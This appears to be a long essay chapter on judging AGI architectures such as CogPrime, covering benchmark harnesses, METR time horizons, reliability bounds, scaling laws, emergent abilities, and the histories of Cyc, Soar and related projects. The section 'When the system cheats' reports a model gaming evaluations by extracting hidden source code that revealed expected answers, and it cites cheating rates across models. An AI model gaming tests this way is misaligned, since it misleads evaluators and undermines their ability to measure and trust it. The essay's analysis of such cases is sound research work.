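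Anderson and Lebiere graded ACT-R and classical connectionism, the neural-network tradition of the 1980s, from "best" to "worst" on twelve criteria: flexible behaviour, real-time performance, adaptive behaviour, a vast knowledge base, dynamic behaviour (coping with the unexpected), knowledge integration, natural language, consciousness, learning, development, evolution and realisation in the brain. ACT-R received "best" for real-time performance, "worse" for natural language and development, and "worst" for evolution. Connectionism did better on language and development but also received "worst" for evolution.

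People who grade their own theory have the conflict of interest that Rohrer describes, but these two gave theirs several bad marks. They wanted to stop theorists from concentrating on what their theories already did well. The criteria about knowledge integration and dynamic behaviour matter a great deal for an AGI design such as CogPrime, but those about evolution and the brain hardly matter, because CogPrime is not a model of the brain.

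Cognitive scientists usually support an architecture by showing that its output fits human data, such as reaction times. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000) that a good fit alone is almost no evidence for a theory. A reader also needs to know which results the theory rules out, how precisely the experimenters measured the actual result, and whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory.

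Suppose people take 900, 700 and 600 milliseconds on their first three attempts at a task. A model with three free parameters may fit these times perfectly, but it might have fitted 600, 700 and 900 equally well. If so, its success has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Now suppose a different model predicts, before the experiment, that the third time will be between 580 and 620 milliseconds, when any time from 300 to 900 seemed equally plausible. If the model were wrong, its prediction would still have about a 1 in 15 chance of being correct. A correct prediction could therefore multiply the odds on the model by up to 15, if the experimenters measured the time accurately enough to know that it fell in the range.

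ACT-R's users can reduce the problem by fixing some values across experiments, such as the 50 milliseconds they normally allow for one step of thought. The objection also applies to AGI projects that do not model people. If a team adjusts its architecture after seeing the test tasks, a good score on them shows only that the architecture is adjustable, so the team needs to test it on new tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

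ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. The test therefore measures learning as well as success, much as the video-game competition proposed by Adams and colleagues would.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that it still fits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores on the semi-private set of games:

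| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

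The model was the same throughout, so the low score reflects Astra's difficulty working out the games from its own notes, rather than an inability to work them out. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would have difficulty too. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and uses it to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The adapter is a better guide to how the model performs with the memory its developer designed for it.

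OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

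François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair if testers report them along with the cost. But he also told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue". The different settings confused many outlets, including TNW, which compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

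The case offers some support to people who build integrated architectures, because changing how a model uses its memory made an enormous difference to what it could do. But if they added both a reasoning engine and a better memory to a language model and compared the result with the same model in a poor harness, they could easily credit the reasoning engine with a gain that came entirely from the memory. To measure what the reasoning engine adds, they would need to give the comparison model an equally good memory.

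A score of 99.9% leaves the test almost no room to measure a better system. Astra at maximum effort in the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among people who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize declined to call it AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. Intelligence also does not guarantee usefulness. Zvi, in *AI #197*, a blog post from December 2026, judged Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be intelligent but in many ways less useful.

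### When the system cheats

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. Roughly, METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes people, h is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With a horizon of 10 hours and β = 1, for example, the model would succeed on 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks.

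METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

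| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have solved the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set were designed to take people 16 hours or more, so a few decisions about how to treat cheating could change the result substantially.

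METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

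Some of the uncertainty comes from the model and some from the test. A model that searches for hidden answers shows some skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure, and gives its users reason to be wary of it. The test had hidden answers that a model could reach. Prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced a different range.

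The problem is worse when models cheat at different rates, because the same test then overstates some models' abilities more than others'. The Center for AI Safety built the CheatBench benchmark to measure these rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports probabilities of cheating from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

Even without cheating, a time horizon is less exact than it looks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

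METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new version of the test, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But models did badly when the work required judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models designed evaluations, but METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

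Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work because a computer must be able to mark the answers, which favours tidy tasks. Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks should do much better than that if those tasks were typical of OpenAI's. The comparison supports Naam's main point, but it is rough because OpenAI estimated both the durations and the success rates, and its staff may have used several models.

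### What a run of successes can establish

Suppose a robot makes coffee successfully in 300 houses. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without failing. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

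A 1% failure rate may still be too high. A robot that failed on 1% of its jobs would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 100.

The trials also have to be independent. If the robot visited 30 houses ten times each, and a robot that succeeds once in a house always succeeds there, the 300 successes count as only 30, and the bound is nearly 10%.

The test tasks must also be representative of the work the robot will do. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A test with nine monitoring tasks for every coding task would give a success rate of about 74%, and one with the opposite mixture would give about 30%. Nobody knows the right mixture for a system meant to handle almost anything, so the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only for the mixture of tasks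 in the test.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why testing cannot establish very high reliability. Regulators may require that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take about 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good development methods, backup systems and formal proof, and concluded that none of it could make up for so large a shortfall in testing. Backup systems, for example, help less than expected because separately written programs sometimes fail on the same difficult inputs.

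An AGI that tutors students would not need this level of reliability, but one with access to power stations might. Goertzel's claim that a well-designed AGI should behave far more ethically than any human would be especially hard to test, because the worst lapses might be rare. Even 3,000 trials without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand. CogPrime is also supposed to keep learning and eventually rewrite itself, so the results of earlier trials may no longer apply after a substantial change.

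## Predicting a large system from smaller ones

Funders often have to decide whether to pay for a large system before anyone can test it. If its developers can build the same design at several smaller sizes, they can measure each version, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size they want. Developers of language models do this routinely because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once.

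Researchers usually measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 1/5 would have a loss of 1.6.

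### A worked extrapolation

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a system's performance from its size, data or computation. A common form is

L(C) = a + b·C^(−k)

C is the amount of computation used in training and L is the loss. The constant a is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since no model can predict text perfectly. The avoidable part of the loss is b when C = 1, and each tenfold increase in C multiplies it by 10^(−k).

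Suppose a team trains four models with C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and measures losses of 3.50, 3.09, 2.76 and 2.50. These invented results fit a = 1.5, b = 2 and k = 0.1. For a model with 10,000 times the computation of the largest run, C is 10⁷ and the prediction is

L = 1.5 + 2 × (10⁷)^(−0.1) ≈ 1.90

Now suppose the avoidable loss actually falls with k = 0.08 beyond the largest run. The error grows with distance.

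| C | Predicted loss (k = 0.10) | Actual loss (k = 0.08) | Excess in the avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 2.30 | 2.33 | 5% |
| 10⁵ | 2.13 | 2.19 | 10% |
| 10⁷ | 1.90 | 1.98 | 20% |

To close the 0.08 gap to the promised 1.90, the team would need C = 10⁸, ten times the planned computation.

The four results don't determine the formula well. A law with a = 1.7, b = 1.81 and k = 0.117 fits all four to within about 0.01, yet it predicts a loss of 1.97 at C = 10⁷ and implies that no amount of computation could bring the loss below 1.7. The two laws' predictions for a fifth run at C = 10⁴ would differ by only 0.02.

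### Three forecasts for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell smoothly as a power law over eight orders of magnitude of computation, with an exponent of about 0.05. The network's shape mattered little compared with its size. Their formula had no constant term, so it implied that loss would approach zero, which they knew was impossible. They also calculated that their laws would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, where the loss predicted from computation would fall below the lowest loss possible with the amount of training data. They warned that this parameter count could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction because it depended heavily on the exponents.

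The same study found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is the amount of computation, and so advised developers to put most of any extra computation into a larger model rather than more data. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found an exponent of about 0.5. With a thousand times more computation, the best model would be about 155 times larger under the first exponent but only about 32 times larger under the second.

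Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the training schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, however much data the run was meant to represent. This made models trained on less data look worse than they would have with a suitable schedule, so Kaplan and colleagues underestimated how quickly the data should grow. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and the relationship curves slightly at larger sizes.

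To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues used it to predict the best model size for the training budget of Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. They predicted between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues, whose largest models had about 1.5 billion, gives between 500 and 800 billion, depending on the assumed training batch size. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on over four times as much data as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and tied in two.

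This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. It is weaker evidence that 70 billion parameters was the best size, since Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale. Their three methods of estimating the exponent also gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The uncertainty ranges they reported for the highest and lowest estimates do not overlap, so at least one of those ranges must be too narrow.

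The forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) extrapolated much further. OpenAI fitted a law of the form above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results, it used the law to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. According to the report, the law predicted the loss "with high accuracy".

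OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

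These results are impressive, but outsiders can check little of them. OpenAI published graphs of the predictions but gave no figure for their error, and it withheld the model's size, architecture and the amount of computation. It also acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. For example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

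### The dispute over sudden abilities

Loss is useful to developers, but most people want to know what a system will be able to do. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues' law had correctly favoured a smaller model, but it did not forecast that score.

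Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Goertzel uses the word differently, for structures that form within a system's knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

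Another of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause and recommended trying one that read text in both directions. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model without that change, later did better than chance. When a system fails at one size, a critic can easily blame the design for a failure that more computation would fix.

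In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its errors are independent, its chance of a correct answer is its accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all ten digits are right |
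|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily at producing digits, but someone who sees only the final scores might think it suddenly learned arithmetic. A forecaster who had measured per-digit accuracy could have predicted the jump in those scores.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer rose before its score did. But they considered the explanation incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer.

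*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the explanation on MMLU and a similar exam, using two measures that change continuously. One is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The other is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. Both measures, like accuracy, began to improve sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some sudden abilities but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in a network's internal representations.

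Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". He was talking about models of one kind at different sizes, so his remark isn't an objection to cognitive synergy. His work doesn't show whether a reasoning engine and a program learner can help each other.

### Predicting task scores since GPT-4

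Later studies disagree about how often developers can predict scores on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Small changes to an experiment could also alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, one team found that performance rose and fell, while another found a clean scaling law. Their experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one team's results seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but the trend was visible across another team's wider range.

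Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to their dependence on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 30% will choose it if the three wrong ones have 24%, 23% and 23%, but not if one of them has 60%. A forecaster therefore has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change as well as the probability of the right one.

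Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. Forecasters often predict the loss from the computation and then the score from the loss, which compounds the errors of the two steps. The researchers, who worked at Apple, predicted the score directly with the formula

−ln Q = A·C^(−α)

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants fitted to each test. Across 12 tests, their predictions for larger models were wrong by an average of two percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

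Their largest model used only 6.7 times as much computation as the largest one in the fitted data, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of a thousand. They fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance. The method can therefore predict how an ability will improve once it has appeared, but it is little help in predicting when a missing one will appear.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts scores with a neural network instead of a single formula, and gives the network more detailed inputs because scores depend on more than computation or loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even when the architecture changes. This could help researchers compare architectures that learn by predicting text, but CogPrime has no single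 loss of this kind.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement, rewarding them for correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted this stage better than a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

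This forecasts how one model will continue to learn, and only up to twice the computation. But the study also found that methods that look better with little computation can be worse with a lot, which matters for judging any design. In an invented example with R₀ = 0 and B = 1, method X has a ceiling of 50% and M = 1,000, while method Y has a ceiling of 60% and M = 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, X solves 25% of problems and Y solves 15%. After 100,000, X solves about 50% and Y about 58%.

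An integrated architecture could likewise perform poorly at first and well later. But a bad design would also be expected to perform poorly at first, so developers would need to estimate the architecture's ceiling from its performance curve.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses results from models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematical reasoning. The prediction was accurate, though the new model was only a little over twice the size of the largest in the fitted data. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers agents that learn to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. Its laws made accurate predictions for up to 100 times as much computation. Elo ratings, which compare players with one another, were much more predictable than average game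 scores. In Craftax, however, the best model size did not always increase with the amount of computation, so a developer who assumed it did could have chosen the wrong size.

A system can also use more computation after training, for instance by making several attempts at a problem. Krajewski and colleagues measured Q, the chance that at least one of n attempts at a programming problem succeeds. They found that −ln Q fell roughly as a power of n, and fell faster for models with more training. A law fitted to smaller models and at most 32 attempts predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

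Suppose a model solves 20% of problems at the first attempt and −ln Q falls as n^(−0.5). With 16 attempts, it would solve about 67%. It would solve 97% if every problem were equally difficult and the attempts were independent. The measure assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run each program against a set of tests, but a person asking for advice may have no way to tell which of 16 answers is right.

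### What a sound extrapolation requires

The design must be the same at every size. Even a detail such as the training schedule can spoil the comparison, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. The test conditions must also stay the same, since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 shifted by tens of points when only the harness changed.

Developers also need results from several systems that span a wide range of sizes. If a formula has three constants to fit, three results can usually determine the curve but leave none to check it. A fourth and fifth result can reveal that the formula is wrong. The range should be wide compared with the distance of the forecast. If a team's test systems differ in size by only a factor of ten, the team should be much less confident in a forecast for a system 10,000 times larger.

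A team should record its prediction for the large system before it sees the result. Otherwise, if it can choose among five formulas and four ways of scoring, it has 20 chances to find a combination that would have worked. The record should include the expected error, because almost any result can seem close to a forecast that doesn't state one.

The last condition is that the larger system must not need a new mechanism. Four points on a smooth curve cannot show that a system will do something that requires a component it lacks. Developers can rarely be sure that this condition holds, but they can look for signs that it doesn't, such as a task on which every version scores at chance.

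### Could an integrated architecture meet these conditions?

To produce a scaling curve, CogPrime's developers would first need a crude version with every component in place. They could then run it with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computation, increase its memory and experience according to a fixed rule, and test it at each scale on the same unfamiliar tasks. Adding components one at a time does not produce a scaling curve, because each version is a different design. If tricky cognitive synergy holds, the results might also stay poor until the team adds the last component.

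Even then, the last condition would be hard to meet. Goertzel expects a mature system to form large structures in its knowledge, including a model of itself. If intelligence depends on these structures, and they appear only in versions larger than any the team has tested, the team will learn little about the large version from the small ones. He also expects an advanced CogPrime to rewrite its own algorithms, and it would then no longer have the same design as the smaller versions.

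Goertzel's overview does not use a curve of this kind to argue for CogPrime. The game-playing agents in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* are a closer precedent for CogPrime than language models because they act in a simulated world, but they are not integrated architectures. They learn with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates future reward.

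CogPrime's developers could test a narrower prediction before finishing the system. Cognitive synergy is supposed to limit combinatorial explosion, so they could measure how many steps PLN explores to find proofs of different lengths, with and without help from the other components. Suppose the number of steps triples with each extra inference when PLN works alone, but grows by only half with help. If these rates continued, a proof of 20 inferences would take about 3.5 billion steps alone and about 3,300 with help. Measurements at lengths from 3 to 10 would not prove that the lower rate continues to 20, but they would test the theory's most important claim, that synergy slows this growth.

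An architecture built around a language model is easier to measure at different sizes, because its developers can replace the model with a larger one from the same family. The architecture's scores might rise only because the model improved, so developers should plot the difference between the full architecture's score and the model's score alone. If the architecture adds 20 points to a small model, 12 to a medium one and 6 to a large one, it will probably add little to an even larger one. The difference can also grow with size. Wei and colleagues describe a study in which training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved a model with roughly 100 billion.

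## How earlier large projects turned out

When a team has no smaller versions to extrapolate from, a judge can start with the success rate of similar projects, known as the reference class, and adjust it for whatever sets the new design apart. This helps the judge avoid being persuaded by a detailed and intelligent description alone, since many designs that never worked had one too.

*40 Years of Cognitive Architectures* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2018) estimates that several hundred cognitive architectures exist. It reviews 84, of which 49 were still being developed, and identifies more than 900 practical projects that used them. Builders had often validated their architectures with demonstrations in simulated or simplified settings, and had rarely compared them directly with others. None of the 84 had reached human-level general intelligence.

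Laplace's rule of succession uses such a record to estimate the chance that the next attempt succeeds. If every possible success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that chance after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no successes in 84 attempts, it is 1/86, or about 1.2%. But many of the 84 were theories of psychology or control systems for robots, and their builders never promised human-level AGI. Counting only five ambitious projects, all unsuccessful, gives 1/7, or about 14%.

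The data don't show which of these classes is right, so anyone judging an architecture has to look at what individual projects promised and why they fell short.

### Cyc and the million axioms

Douglas Lenat left a professorship at Stanford in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people write it down. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

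Lenat's evidence came partly from two of his own programs. The first, AM, was developed in the 1970s and started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered the prime numbers but then stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, EURISKO, could also create new rules of thumb. It helped Lenat win a war-game tournament two years in a row, although he gave himself 60% of the credit. EURISKO eventually stalled too, and Lenat concluded that such programs stall because they contain too little knowledge.

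Lenat also argued that people would have to supply the first million or so axioms by hand, because a program can't understand the texts it might learn from without everyday knowledge. It needs such knowledge to tell that "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but means the demonstrators if "feared" becomes "advocated". He expected that, from the mid-1990s, these axioms would let the system gather more knowledge by reading and learning.

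In 1995 Lenat wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had started Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success". *DOUG LENAT*, a biographical sketch, quotes him as saying that anyone with "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works" should take it. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* reprints part of a 2001 article by Clive Thompson, which reports that Lenat had put the chance of success at 10 to 20%. He had expected the work to take twenty years and cost tens of millions of dollars. The two ranges describe different outcomes, and neither source shows that he wrote a number down in 1984. If they reflect what he thought then, Cyc's failure would be weak evidence against his judgement, because he had expected it.

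Lenat's forecasts became much bolder once the work was under way. In *CYC*, a midterm report (1990), Lenat and Guha argued that the project might conclude within five years. In 1995, after a person-century of work and about a million axioms entered, Lenat's hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years were "very high". In 2001 he expected the system to hold 100 million assertions by 2007. In 2002 he told the Los Angeles Times, "We stand on the threshold of success". In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he attributed the decision to commercialise the system partly to "the doneness of Cyc".

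Cyc never reached the point where it could teach itself. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a history by Yuxi Liu, who puts the project's total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that the work would need at least 1,000 person-years and probably twice that. The project received roughly that much, so a lack of effort doesn't convincingly explain the failure.

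Lenat's threshold closely resembles Goertzel and Wigmore's critical level of completeness. He improved on theirs by giving a number, but it rose from a million axioms in the original plan to about ten million facts by 1991. In 2001 he drew a learning curve on which the system would take off with the help of volunteers on the internet. Each revision may have been reasonable when he made it, but together they meant that no result could show the threshold did not exist.

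Outsiders found the system very hard to evaluate. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, wrote that AI researchers generally regarded it as "a very elaborate failure" and seldom used it, even when they needed a source of everyday knowledge. He wanted a proper evaluation, in case they were neglecting something valuable, and explained why nobody had done one:

- Cyc had no particular task to perform, so an outsider could not tell which tests were fair.
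- People had written the assertions by hand, so nearly all of them were presumably true. An evaluator would have to measure what was missing, and nobody has a list of everything that counts as common sense.
- Newcomers found the system difficult to use and its internals harder still to inspect, so any evaluation would depend on help from Lenat's team.

Davis also pointed out that customers had paid Cyc's bills for 30 years and must have been reasonably satisfied. He could not say what this meant without knowing how they used the system. Their payments are good evidence that Cyc was useful for something, but a company may pay for help searching its databases without caring whether the software has common sense.

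Lenat had claimed that only hand-coding, not statistics, could resolve puzzles like the one about the demonstrators. The strongest evidence against this is that by 2019 a language model trained on ordinary text, with some further training on similar puzzles, had answered about 90% of a standard set correctly. This shows that hand-coding was not the only way, though it doesn't prove that a larger Cyc would have failed.

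### The Fifth Generation, Soar, ACT-R and the Human Brain Project

These four projects differed greatly in size and aim.

| Project | Claim | Evidence at the start | Time and money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason and converse in ordinary language | Early expert systems and the logic-programming language Prolog | 1982 to 1992; about $400 million | Parallel computers designed for logic, and free software that few people used |
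| Soar | An architecture capable of general intelligence | One way of setting sub-goals worked on many small problems | Since the early 1980s; mostly research grants | Simulated pilots, robots and models of human behaviour |
| ACT-R | A unified theory of human thought | Good fits to laboratory data on memory | Since the 1970s, including earlier versions; mostly research grants | Hundreds of models, and tutoring software for schools |
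| Human Brain Project (European Union) | A simulation of the whole human brain | Models of a small piece of rat cortex | 2013 to 2023; about €600 million | Brain atlases and shared computing services, but no simulated human brain |

The Fifth Generation team built most of the hardware it had planned. By the time the machines were ready, ordinary processors had improved so much that specialized logic processors had little advantage. The machines also did not hold conversations, because faster inference did not supply the necessary knowledge or flexibility, so a working component was again weak evidence that the whole system would work.

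Soar did best where its users could describe the work in rules. In 1997 its simulated pilots flew the American fixed-wing aircraft in a large military training exercise. They followed orders, communicated with one another and changed their plans when the situation changed. Combining these abilities in one system was an achievement, but experts had supplied thousands of rules about air combat, and the pilots could not have used those rules for unrelated work.

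ACT-R's main practical success was in education. Its theory of how people acquire skills led to software that tracks which steps a pupil has mastered. In a large trial in American schools, RAND found that an algebra course built around this software had no benefit in the first year but a moderate benefit in high schools in the second. This result is good evidence for part of the theory, but it has little to do with whether ACT-R could become an AGI, which was never its main purpose.

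The Human Brain Project grew out of work by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and its management. The leadership changed, and the project turned towards tools that many laboratories could use, so the original claim was never properly tested.

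It is doubtful that all four projects belong in a reference class for judging CogPrime. Markram wanted the Human Brain Project to copy a brain, whereas Goertzel designed an architecture. The Human Brain Project can help estimate how often large research projects meet their original dates, but it is much less relevant to whether uncertain logic and evolutionary learning can work together.

### Webmind, OpenCog and Hyperon

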